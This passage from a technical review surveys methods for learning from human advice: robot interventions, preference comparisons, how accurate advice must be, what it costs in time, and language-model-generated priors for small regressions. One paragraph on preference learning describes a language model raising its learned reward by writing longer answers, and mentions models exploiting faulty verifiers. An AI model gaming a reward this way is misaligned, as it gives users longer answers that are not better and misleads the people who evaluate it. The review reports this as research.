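| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first two tasks, ten times as many demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections. The dashboard task requires two arms to lift a panel together and line up several pins. Imitation succeeded about a third of the time, so the demonstrations contained useful information that was not exploited through trial and error. Flipping is a weak test of live advice because the researchers describe interventions in that task as difficult and undesirable.

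The comparison did not give both methods equal human time, and the researchers don't report how much each used. They limited attempts to 10 seconds for the memory card and 20 for the dashboard. If each attempt ran to the limit, 200 demonstrations would take about 33 and 67 minutes of steering, not counting the time to reset the parts. HIL-SERL trained for an hour and a half on the memory card and two hours on the dashboard, with a person watching. Live advice therefore probably took more attention, though perhaps less steering. On the dashboard, someone also had to reset the parts by hand after each attempt, so even a robot that received no corrections needed a person nearby.

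The demonstrations and corrections also differed in content. A demonstration shows a good path from start to finish, while a correction shows how to recover from a mistake the robot has made. If a robot that imitates a path has a 1% chance of straying at each step, it has a 37% chance of staying on the path for 100 steps. Once it strays, the demonstrations may not help. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers could record the corrections one robot receives and give them to a second robot before it starts training. If the second robot did equally well, the content of the corrections would explain the gain.

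### A task that HIL-SERL did not learn

In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) tried HIL-SERL on a longer task, in which a robot routes a cable around a post and plugs it into a socket. They compared HIL-SERL with imitation and with their own method, Res-HIL, which also uses interventions. Training with interventions took up to 45 minutes on the tasks below.

| Method | Demonstrations | Peg in a hole, hard version | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
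|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20 | 28% | 46% | 70% |
| Imitation | 100 | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| HIL-SERL | 20 | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL | 20 | 96% | 88% | 100% |

HIL-SERL has to learn the whole task during practice. Res-HIL starts with a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, keeps it fixed, and learns an adjustment to add to each action. The adjustment is zero at first, so the robot initially follows the imitation policy. When a person intervenes, the program trains the adjustment to match the difference between the person's action and the imitation policy's action. It also deducts 0.05 from the reward for the last step before the intervention, 0.03 from the reward for the second-to-last step, and 0.018 from the reward for the third-to-last.

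HIL-SERL might have learned the cable task with more time, since Luo and colleagues gave it six hours for the timing belt. The results still allow a rough comparison at equal human time. Collecting 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour. At that rate, 20 would take about 12 minutes, so with 45 minutes of training Res-HIL needed a person for about 57 minutes. For nearly the same human time, live corrections in Res-HIL beat extra demonstrations by eight percentage points in both versions of the cable task, while HIL-SERL did not learn the task despite live corrections. The eight-point gain can't be attributed to the timing of the advice alone, because the learning methods also differed.

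How a learner uses corrections evidently matters a great deal. Iavorskaia and colleagues also trained a simpler version of Res-HIL that received interventions but had neither the reward penalty nor direct training on the person's actions. Its adjustment also did not start at zero. Its success rate did not exceed 24% on any task. On an easy version of the peg task, removing only the direct training on human actions cut success from 100% to 20%. HIL-SERL solved the same easy task without treating human actions as correct answers, so such training is not always necessary.

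### Credit for the mistakes before a correction

If a person rescues a failing attempt, the robot still receives the reward for success. Suppose the robot starts to drift off course at step 40, the person takes over at step 60, and the task succeeds at step 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, a bad move at step 50 gets a value of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, the same as a good move would. The robot may therefore learn to repeat the mistakes that made the person step in.

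Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their method, PACT, interprets each intervention as a comparison, in which the person's action is better than the one the robot would have taken. It uses the comparison in three steps:

1. A model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete. A drop in this estimate before an intervention marks the start of a suspect stretch.
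2. If the learned values rank the robot's action above the person's at the moment of takeover, PACT subtracts the difference from the target values in the suspect stretch. The last step of the stretch gets the full deduction and the first about 5% of it.
3. The training objective also pulls the policy towards the person's action and pushes it away from the robot's.

Across five tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and cut the share of steps under human control from 47% to 32%. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10% to 62.5%. HIL-SERL had reached 100% on every task in its developers' laboratory, so its results seem to depend heavily on the task, the robot, the operator and the settings.

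PACT did not make the value estimates more accurate in general. HIL-SERL overestimated the value of suspect stretches on all five tasks, as Liu, Liu and colleagues expected, but PACT underestimated it, and its error was larger on four tasks. The robot may benefit simply from avoiding whatever it did just before a correction, even if the penalty is too harsh.

Even the person's own actions are not all worth learning from. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly each stored step would change the randomness of the policy. On average, steps from interventions had about 50 times as much influence as steps from the robot's own exploration. Too much influence can make the policy settle on one behaviour before it has tried the alternatives. In one task, a cube could be in either of two positions, and a robot that settled too early on the first was slow to learn the second.

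E2HiL therefore excludes the most influential 10% and the least influential 5% of steps from each policy update. Most of the discarded steps came from human interventions. Across six tasks, average success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 59% to 50%. When Deng and colleagues discarded the same share of steps at random on one task, they did not get a comparable improvement, so the gain there came from choosing which steps to drop.

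### When the corrections are poor

An operator can take over a robot arm fairly easily with a 3D mouse, but taking over a humanoid robot is harder because the operator has to match the robot's posture with their own body and then control its hands with little sense of touch. *ROVE* (2026) describes how even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hands back before they make progress. In its experiments, robots that imitated the interventions did worse on both tasks than robots trained on demonstrations alone, and often became hesitant too.

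ROVE separates the operator's adjustment period from the recovery that follows, and places a large penalty at the boundary between them. It also learns values weighted towards the better outcomes seen in each situation. Suppose half of the attempts from some position end in success, worth 1, and half in failure, worth 0. An ordinary average gives the position a value of 0.5. If the training objective penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the value is 0.9, so clumsy attempts only slightly lower the value of a position from which recovery is possible. Over repeated rounds of practice and intervention, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

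A correction can also be precise in one respect and arbitrary in another. When plugging in a charger, a person may always lower it by the same amount but approach from slightly different sides. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, trained a model to predict both the average correction and how much it varies in each dimension of movement. The robot's policy then has to keep this distance small:

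average over dimensions of (robot's action − predicted human action)² / variance of the corrections

Suppose the robot's action differs from the predicted one by 2 mm both vertically and sideways. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 1 mm vertically and 4 mm sideways, the vertical difference adds 4 to the sum and the sideways one only 0.25. The robot therefore has to follow the person closely in height but is freer to find its own sideways movement.

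BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time across three physical tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% for RLT, a method that uses corrections without such distinctions. Both started from the same policy, which already succeeded at charging a phone 90% of the time. With equal amounts of practice data, RLT lowered that rate to 58%, while BEE raised it to 100%. RLT recovered to 97% with about three times as much data.

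However, consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always makes the same mistake, the corrections vary little, and BEE would constrain the robot most tightly to them. The task reward works against this constraint, but Zhao and colleagues designed their method for variable corrections, not consistently wrong ones.

### Interventions without a person

Interventions can also be automatic. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a program that derives all its interventions from a single demonstration. A window moves along the demonstrated path as the robot practises. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the program moves the robot to it. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of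 the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening for good.

AutoSERL uses fixed advice, and HIL-SERL uses live advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested both on the same tasks, along with SERL, an earlier system that learns from demonstrations without interventions. SERL and HIL-SERL both started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | SERL: success in the time AutoSERL needed | AutoSERL: minutes to 50 successes out of 50 | HIL-SERL: minutes to the same |
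|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 40% | 8 | 6 |
| Plug insertion | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 0% | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 12% | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging a spoon | 0% | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 0% | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL matched or beat human interventions on five of the six tasks. One demonstration applied throughout training also worked far better than 20 used only as training data. On these tasks, much of the benefit of interventions therefore seems to come from keeping the robot near a workable path while it learns, which doesn't require a person's judgement at the time.

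Every attempt began from the same position, which favoured a program that follows one path. The researchers later varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still beat SERL, but they did not repeat the comparison with HIL-SERL. They acknowledge that a single demonstration can't show how to recover from many kinds of failure. Training still required a person to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

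Automatic guidance can also do harm. With the moving window but no recovery step, the robot did worse than with no interventions, because the window sometimes led it into positions from which it couldn't escape. When the interventions continued indefinitely on the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined as the robot came to rely on them. With the full method, the robot improved on its advice, learning to insert the plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99.

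### Comparisons that define the goal

Each of these robots has a task that it either completes or doesn't, whatever its adviser thinks. For many other tasks, such as making a simulated robot move gracefully, no one can write down a reward, though people can say which of two attempts they prefer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents from such choices. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe it, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A model then learns a reward that explains the choices. In the standard form, if the clips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

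1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The agent then trains on the learned reward as usual. Several copies of the reward model predict each human choice, and the system shows people the pairs on which the copies disagree most. People may need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

Developers apply the same idea to language models by having people compare whole answers. These comparisons mostly define the goal, so they are not an inductive bias. PACT also learns from comparisons, but its robots get a separate reward for completing the task, which can outweigh a bad correction.

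Random mistakes in people's choices shrink the differences between learned rewards. Suppose two answers differ by 3 in true reward, so that people would prefer the better one 95% of the time. If 20% of the choices flip at random, the recorded choices favour it only 77% of the time, and a model fitted to this pair learns a difference of about 1.2, which still ranks the better answer first. This much noise calls for about 2.8 times as many comparisons, by the sample-size rule for random noise given earlier.

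Consistent mistakes are more serious. Suppose people choose between answers as if each earned one point for being correct and half a point for every extra 100 words, and nobody notices. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one then has a half-point advantage, and people choose it 62% of the time. Collecting more comparisons only measures this preference more precisely. A language model trained on the learned reward can then raise its score by writing longer answers, much as models trained with faulty verifiers learned to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepted.

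Choosing an answer because it is longer is a mistake only if the goal is correctness, and checking the facts can expose that mistake. If the goal is whatever people choose, their preference for long answers is part of the goal. Researchers can measure the effect of wrong comparisons only when they have a standard separate from people's choices, such as the score in a video game.

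## Who gives the advice, how often it is wrong and what it costs

To measure the harm that wrong advice does, researchers have to control how often advice is wrong. People can't make mistakes at a chosen rate, so researchers often use a simulated adviser, a program that is given the right answer and replaces it with a wrong one at that rate. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but the results apply to people only if people make similar mistakes.

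Few of the gains discussed so far came from outside experts' advice. Das and colleagues took most of their rules from inspecting the data. Karanam and colleagues took independence statements from the networks that had generated their data, Ross and colleagues marked patterns they had planted themselves, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had programs answer the questions about word sentiment. The main exceptions are the doctors who supplied rules for breast cancer, the researchers who judged keywords for Micallef and colleagues, the law student who wrote rules about contracts, the people who marked images and reviews, and the operators who corrected robots.

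Such substitutes tend to inflate results. Someone who planted an error knows exactly where advice is needed. A program that holds the solution can give advice immediately in every situation, without the boredom that affects people. Its mistakes are usually random, while a person can make the same mistake every time. The test worlds are also often small. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that grid worlds are popular because they allow fast experiments and require no special knowledge from users. They call for more research on which methods work best when feedback is poor.

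### How much wrong advice a learner can take

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots to wipe a table with a cup in the way. A robot earned 1 point for finishing, lost 1 for a mistake that made it impossible to continue, and lost 0.01 for any other step. The adviser was a program that had already learned the task. For groups of 100 learners, the researchers varied three settings:

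- frequency, the chance of advice at each step (25% to 100%)
- consistency, the share of the advice that was right (25% to 100%)
- obedience, the share of the advice that the learner followed (0% to 100%)

How often the advice was right mattered far more than how often it was given. When learners received advice at a quarter of the steps, advice that was 75% right was not significantly better than none, and advice that was 80% right gave about the same results as none. Advice that was 95% right worked nearly as well as perfect advice. Perfect advice helped a lot even when the learner followed only a quarter of it. When the advice was 75% right, giving it more often slightly lowered the reward.

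The threshold is high because one wrong move can end an attempt. If a robot always follows advice, receives it at a quarter of its steps, and 75% of the advice is right, it follows wrong advice at one step in 16. It then has a 28% chance of getting through 20 steps without following any wrong advice, compared with 78% if 95% of the advice is right.

When the advice was poor, learners that followed a random quarter of it did much better than learners that followed all of it. They could not tell good advice from bad, and did better because they took less bad advice. Following a quarter of constant advice amounts to following all the advice from someone who gives it a quarter as often. When the advice was perfect, the learners that followed all of it did better.

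In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found a much lower threshold in a different task. Their learner had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and earned 1 point for every step the pole stayed up. They first compared four ways of using the advice when it came at every step and half of it was wrong.

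| Method | What the advice changes | Result when half the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | The scores that the learner compares when it picks an action | Far worse than no advice |
| Control sharing | Who picks the action, the learner or the adviser | Never settled on a solution |
| Reward shaping | The reward for the action | Far worse than no advice |
| Q augmentation | The learned value of the action | Far worse than no advice |

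Raising the accuracy from 50% to 51% made reward shaping slightly better than no advice. The advice added 10 to the reward for the recommended push and subtracted 10 from the reward for the other. At 50% accuracy these amounts average zero, so the advice adds only noise, ten times as large as the real reward. At 51%, the better push gains 0.2 per step on average and the worse one loses 0.2. With only 20 runs per setting, the slight advantage could be due to chance. When advice was 80% right, all four methods learned faster than the unadvised learner, even with advice at only 1% of steps.

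How accurate advice must be to help rather than harm depends partly on whether the learner can recover from a wrong move and partly on how many moves it can choose from. With two options, advice that is 55% right favours the better one by only 1.2 to 1. With four options and errors spread evenly among the other three, the same accuracy favours the best move over each of the others by 3.7 to 1. In a small version of the game Pac-Man, which has four moves, Yu and colleagues found that advice of this accuracy still helped action biasing and control sharing, the two methods that generally made the best use of accurate advice but suffered most from mistakes.

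Researchers also disagree about how often to give advice. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list studies that favour frequent feedback, others that favour a moderate amount, and others in which too much feedback delayed learning. They trained simulated robot arms with two to seven joints to reach a target. Whenever the simulated teacher reported that a movement had increased the distance to the target, the robot undid it and tried another. They reproduced several of the conflicting results by changing the difficulty of the task, and concluded that the best frequency changes as the learner improves.

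### When people advise an agent

Yu and colleagues then replaced the program with ten volunteers, who each trained the learner five times. A run took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the volunteers gave advice at about 1% of the steps, mostly early on. In Pac-Man their advice worked better than the program's, even though the program's came from an optimal strategy. That strategy included only one way to win, and the program rejected every move that departed from it, whereas the volunteers sometimes approved of moving towards the ghost to reach food sooner. Tests with a simulated adviser can therefore also underestimate how useful human advice is. In the pole task, where the situation changes continuously and is harder to judge, the volunteers' advice helped only slightly.

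The kind of advice can matter more than the adviser's knowledge. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help a simulated car climb a hill. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The researchers explained this strategy to all the students. Ten of them then approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and ten recommended the next one. They had half a second per step, which they could adjust, and stopped when they liked. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reuses the results of the trial and gives these figures:

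| | Approval or disapproval | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that was right | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Share of steps with advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |

Yes-or-no verdicts that are right 48% of the time are no better than coin flips, so the policy shaping formula could get almost no information from them. Bignold and colleagues suggest that the students reacted too late. The best direction is usually the same from one step to the next, so late advice to go left is usually still correct, but a late "good" is credited to the wrong action because an untrained car changes its action almost at random. If so, slowing the car might remove much of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of advice. Yu and colleagues let their volunteers slow the game for this reason.

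The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The difference in engagement, meaning the share of steps with advice, is less certain, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the more common 0.05. Their threshold is also the exact p-value of another of their comparisons.

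*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* uses the figures in the table to build "realistic" simulated advisers. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) and *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) also set their advisers' accuracy and frequency from user studies. This is better than assuming perfect advice, but it reproduces only the rate of mistakes. The 2021 program replaces the right action with a wrong one at random. The students who recommended actions made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. Errors that cluster in one place can keep misleading the car there, instead of averaging out over repeated visits as random errors can.

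### Choosing features one at a time

Live feedback can also lead advisers to fit the noise in the data they see. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) gave 25 people with machine learning experience a film review classifier that had trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases. The program showed each person 56 words, one at a time, with short excerpts and the model's scores with and without the word. If the person called the word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the model.

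The scores came from 100 development reviews, which the program did not train on. The test used another 2,500 reviews, which the participants never saw.

| | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants seemed to improve the model by four points, but its score on new reviews fell by 0.011. That drop could be chance (p = 0.23), so the study doesn't prove that their choices did harm, but it does show that the display was misleading. The two scores differed by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, about as much as a score on 100 reviews varies by chance, so anyone who relied on the scores was largely responding to noise.

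Wu and colleagues next simulated such choices in 97,200 runs, with three data sets, three learning algorithms and several ways of choosing. The choices helped slightly with 500 labelled examples, made no clear difference with 1,000 and were harmful with 5,000. Stronger shrinkage made the choices more helpful but produced worse models overall. This fits the theory that advice helps most when labels are scarce, though the simulated users followed formulas based on word sentiment, the displayed score or a mix of the two.

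The design treated every opinion as certain and dropped each rejected word from the model. Wu and colleagues suggest treating such choices as uncertain evidence instead. A program can also correct for opinions that people form from the training statistics it shows them. In a test where 48 people judged how relevant words were to the sentiment of a text, predictions improved when the program assumed that people combine their own knowledge with those statistics in a simple rational way. Micallef and colleagues' advisers also saw training statistics, so their answers may have needed the same correction.

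### Experts and non-experts

Wu and colleagues compared the machine learning practitioners with 100 crowdworkers, who judged words shown with invented scores. Both groups gave a word's sentiment about three times as much weight as its score, and the practitioners agreed with each other more consistently. But the crowdworkers' choices never changed a real model, so we can't tell from the study whose advice was better. The practitioners also weren't experts in the subject, since almost anyone can judge whether a film review is positive.

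Sundin and colleagues compared only one senior adviser with one junior adviser. None of the other user studies here gave domain experts and laypeople the same task and compared the trained models. The volunteers who advised agents had practised the game or been told the solution, so their results are weak evidence about people who have to work out what good advice would be.

Identifying useful features may require less expertise than labelling. In an early experiment on sorting documents by topic, one volunteer with no background in finance often confused reports about company earnings with reports about acquisitions. The same volunteer identified 14 of the 20 most informative words and wrongly chose five others, and these choices still helped the learner.

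Skill at a task does not guarantee good advice either. Cruz and colleagues compared two programs as advisers. The first almost always took the shortest route through the cleaning task and earned 0.11 points per attempt. The second had explored both routes about equally and earned slightly less than zero. Learners advised by the second program learned faster and earned more, because it could also give useful advice in situations the first rarely encountered. Whether the same holds for human advisers is an open question, but a learner that makes beginners' mistakes plausibly needs an adviser who knows how to recover from them.

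### The cost in minutes

Comparisons that count only labels leave out the time people spend giving other kinds of advice. A fair test gives each method the same amount of human time and compares the resulting models. In the document experiment, eight volunteers with little expertise in the topics took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge whether a word was relevant and 14.3 seconds to label a document, so judging five words took about as long as labelling one document.

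Suppose a learner starts with two labelled documents and, in each of five rounds, queries a person for one more document label and judgements on ten words. The seven labels take 100 seconds and the 50 word judgements take 141, about four minutes in total. In that time the same person could have labelled 17 documents. The table gives F1 scores from the experiment, in which a program replayed the volunteers' answers to the learner.

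| Topic | 7 documents (1.7 minutes) | 7 documents and word judgements (4.0 minutes) | 22 documents (5.2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Word judgements helped on all five topics when the number of documents was the same. The right comparison for the same number of minutes is with 17 documents, which should score between the first and last columns. Much or all of the advantage could then disappear on four topics. The words were clearly worth the time on the hurricane topic, since a few of them identify the topic and relevant documents were hard to find.

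How long a judgement takes also depends on the interface. Micallef and colleagues' keyword judgements took about nine seconds each. Participants in the film review study took 17.3 minutes for 56 words, or about 18.5 seconds per word, including the wait while the model retrained. At 14.3 seconds per label, they could have labelled about 70 more documents in the same time. Film reviews may take longer to read, but even 50 more labels would have been a useful addition to a training set of 400. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that labelling more data may be a better use of people's time.

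Labels can also take less time to produce. In simulations on three document tasks, interrupting labellers before they had finished reading was almost always better, although the best moment varied. A fair test should therefore compare advice with labels that people produce efficiently. It should also count the time people spend watching a learner between corrections, or studying examples before they write rules.

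### Letting the learner decide what to ask

A learner can save people effort by asking only the most useful questions. In the document experiment, the program asked first about the words that best separated the documents labelled so far. On the hurricane topic, questions about words brought little further benefit after about ten rounds, so the person could go back to labelling documents. Too many questions can wear people out. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a stream of questions from a learner made some teachers "turn their brain off".

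Advice that covers many situations saves the adviser from repeating it. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated car with 2,304 possible combinations of eight collision sensors and nine speeds. A rule such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right" covers half of them. If the adviser later disagrees with a rule's recommended action, the program shows how the new situation differs from the one in which the adviser gave the rule. The adviser picks the difference that matters, and the program stores it as an exception. Because a wrong rule also covers many situations, the car follows stored advice only 80% of the time at first, and less often in later attempts. The advisers in the paper's tests were simulated.

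The learner can also propose the rules itself. In the method that Odom, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2016) present in *Learning through Advice-Seeking via Transfer*, a program translates rules from one subject to another and asks an expert to correct them:

1. It starts with a rule from a familiar subject, for example that students write papers with their advisers.
2. It looks for relations with a similar structure in the new subject. For films, it might propose that an actor works under anyone else involved in the same film.
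3. It tests the candidates on the training data and keeps the most accurate ones.
4. The expert refines a rule, for instance by adding that the other person must be a director, and says which label to prefer when it applies.
5. The learner uses the refined rule in every gradient, as in the 2015 method of Odom, Khot and colleagues.

With 20% random noise in the training data, this method did as well as or better than automatic transfer on all five data sets. The expert's refinements in the fourth step improved the results on three of them. Some of the advantage over automatic transfer may come from the ratio of negative to positive training examples, which was two to one for the new method and five to one for the alternatives. Training on fewer negatives makes a model more likely to predict a positive, and both measures of success gave extra weight to finding the positive cases.

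The third step would also be a weakness if the noise were systematic. Rules that agree with a labeller's habitual mistake would look accurate on the training data, and the expert might never see the rule that could correct the mistake because the program had already discarded it.

Odom, Kumaraswamy and colleagues argue that refining a rule must take less effort than writing one from scratch, but they did not time either task. An expert who has to understand a machine-made rule before correcting it might not save any time.

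## Language models in place of the human adviser

An expert's time is often the main expense in getting advice, so researchers have started asking language models instead. Programs can already replace people for some kinds of advice, such as interventions that keep a robot near a workable path. A language model can also supply knowledge of the subject, learned from text that people wrote. Researchers have tested this mostly on small regressions with named inputs and few labels, where the language model guesses coefficients in place of an expert such as a doctor.

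### From a prompt to a prior

Zou and Liu prompt the language model to act as an expert statistician. They describe the data set, list the name and meaning of each input, and state that every variable is on a standard scale. They then ask for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, with a sentence of reasoning. They never give the language model the data itself. If it returns 0.3 and 0.1 for the effect of age on blood pressure, the regression uses a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, just as it used the doctor's guess.

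A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) asks the question in 100 ways. A language model rewrites each of the prompt's two parts ten times, and the program uses every combination. The prior for a coefficient is a weighted mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves.

Suppose three equally weighted answers are centred on 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their mixture has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is larger than 0.1 because it includes the disagreement between the answers. If the program instead treated the answers as independent measurements and multiplied the curves together, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.06.

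### Fewer labels in a dementia study

Capstick and colleagues tested priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on an invented equation, four public medical data sets and one private data set. They compared these priors with one they call uninformative, which gives every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For every task and training size, at least one language model's prior gave the best result, but the best model varied. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it added nothing. For diabetes progression, DeepSeek's prior did worse than the uninformative one. The priors cost about $0.07 per data set with GPT-3.5-turbo and $1.26 with GPT-4-turbo.

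The private data came from sensors in the homes of people living with dementia and included 371 labelled days from 78 people. The task was to detect urinary tract infections, and each label required a urine test. Priors from all three language models improved accuracy at every training size. With about 15 labels, the regression with a language model's prior reached an accuracy that the one with the uninformative prior took another 220 days of the study to reach.

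This figure is a saving in labels, converted into days at the rate the study collected them. Capstick and colleagues did not train on the earliest labels, because the sleep sensors the regression relies on arrived partway through the study. The six months are therefore an estimate of what would have happened if all the sensors had been in place from the start.

The private data are a valuable test because GPT-3.5-turbo could recite the first rows of two of the public data sets exactly. But the prior used for comparison was weak. Its standard deviation was fixed at 1 regardless of the data, and an even wider prior that Capstick and colleagues tried, which also contained no knowledge, did slightly better on the infection task and clearly better on two others. The best language models still beat both priors.

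### The same priors against stronger rivals

Zou and Liu compared priors from language models against shrinkage whose strength is fitted to the data, either for all the coefficients together or for each separately. The priors came from Claude Opus 4.7, except for the New York prices, where they used the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the root mean squared error with 20 training examples, averaged over 100 random splits.

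| Data | Zero-centred prior, standard deviation 1 | Best zero-centred prior | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Progression of diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house prices, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California house prices, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

On all four data sets, the language model's prior did better than the kind of baseline that Capstick and colleagues used, with a gain of 13% on diabetes. Against the best zero-centred prior, the diabetes gain shrank to 0.8%, which could be chance. Pooling the answers of both language models raised it to 2.2%. The only clear gain over that prior was on the New York prices, where the error fell by 5.8%. This gain shrank to 2.2% with 50 examples and disappeared with 100.

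On the real California prices, the language model's prior was 25% worse than the best rival, but a few extreme test cases caused the difference. The language model's prior was the most accurate of the priors on test cases within the normal range of the training data. On the full California test set, TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many small tabular data sets, had an error of 0.817, far lower than that of any prior in the table. It was less accurate than the best prior on the other three data sets.

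Zou and Liu then chose 18 more problems by a rule fixed in advance, with Gemini as the adviser. With 20 examples, Gemini's priors beat the strongest zero-centred alternative by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made little difference on eight, and worsened results by 9% to 57% on four. Two of those four were simulated data sets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated.

### Hidden names and wrong descriptions

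Zou and Liu tested whether a prior helps only because it shrinks the coefficients by a suitable amount. They replaced the names of the inputs with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, and Gemini returned means at or near zero, so the useful information came from the names.

The New York data rule out another explanation, that the language model had memorised the data set. They contain 1,434 sales recorded in May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model could still have relied on well-known facts about housing, such as that larger homes cost more.

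Zou and Liu also gave the New York columns neutral names, such as "X1", and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the prior followed the descriptions, and one of these priors gave an error 10% higher than the zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1. When they kept the real names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, so a clear column name can outweigh a wrong description.

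In another test, Zou and Liu generated data from three formulas, including one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and described each situation to the language model without giving it the formula. The model's output had the correct sign for every relevant input and a mean of exactly zero for every irrelevant one, but the effect sizes were inaccurate. Its prior outperformed the strongest competing method on two of the three problems with 20 examples and on none with 50.

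### Why asking again adds almost nothing

Averaging many guesses works well when their errors are independent. If K guesses have the same expected squared error s², and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging 20 guesses reduces the error variance to 5% of a single guess's if their errors are independent, but only to 95% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. Zou and Liu measured correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between rewordings of the prompt and between models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers brought the prior no closer to the true coefficients. A newer Gemini model was more accurate on the simulated California prices, but its errors still had a correlation of 0.96 with Claude's.

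Multiplying the curves together is harmful here because it makes the prior more confident but no more accurate. On the diabetes data, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true coefficients contained 76% of them with one answer and 10% with twenty. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this overconfidence, but its 100 prompts provide little more evidence than one.

Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to report the effect of each input alone, rather than its effect with the other inputs held fixed. Suppose a house's price depends on its floor area, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the number of rooms makes no difference once the area is known. If area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8, rooms alone predict the price with a slope of 0.4, although their coefficient in the full regression is zero. On the simulated California prices, this confusion accounted for 97%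 of the squared error in the prior. Explicitly asking for effects with the other inputs held fixed, and supplying all the correlations, barely helped.

### Letting the data set the trust

The language models' standard deviations don't reliably indicate how far to trust their estimates. The models' 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the data set and the model. Zou and Liu therefore keep the means and estimate the standard deviation, τ, from the data.

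The idea is simplest with uncorrelated inputs. Let D be the average squared difference between the language model's guesses and the estimates from the data alone. Even if every guess were perfect, noise in the data would make D about σ²/n, where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variation that the inputs don't explain. The guesses are responsible only for the excess:

τ² = D − σ²/n, or zero if this is negative

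The weight on the guesses is then σ²/(nD), capped at 1. With σ² = 1 and 20 examples, noise accounts for 0.05 of D. If D is 0.06, the guesses are about as close to the data as perfect ones would be, and they get a weight of 83%. If D is 0.5, the weight falls to 10%. Estimating a separate τ for each coefficient never clearly helped, probably because 20 examples are too few to judge each guess on its own.

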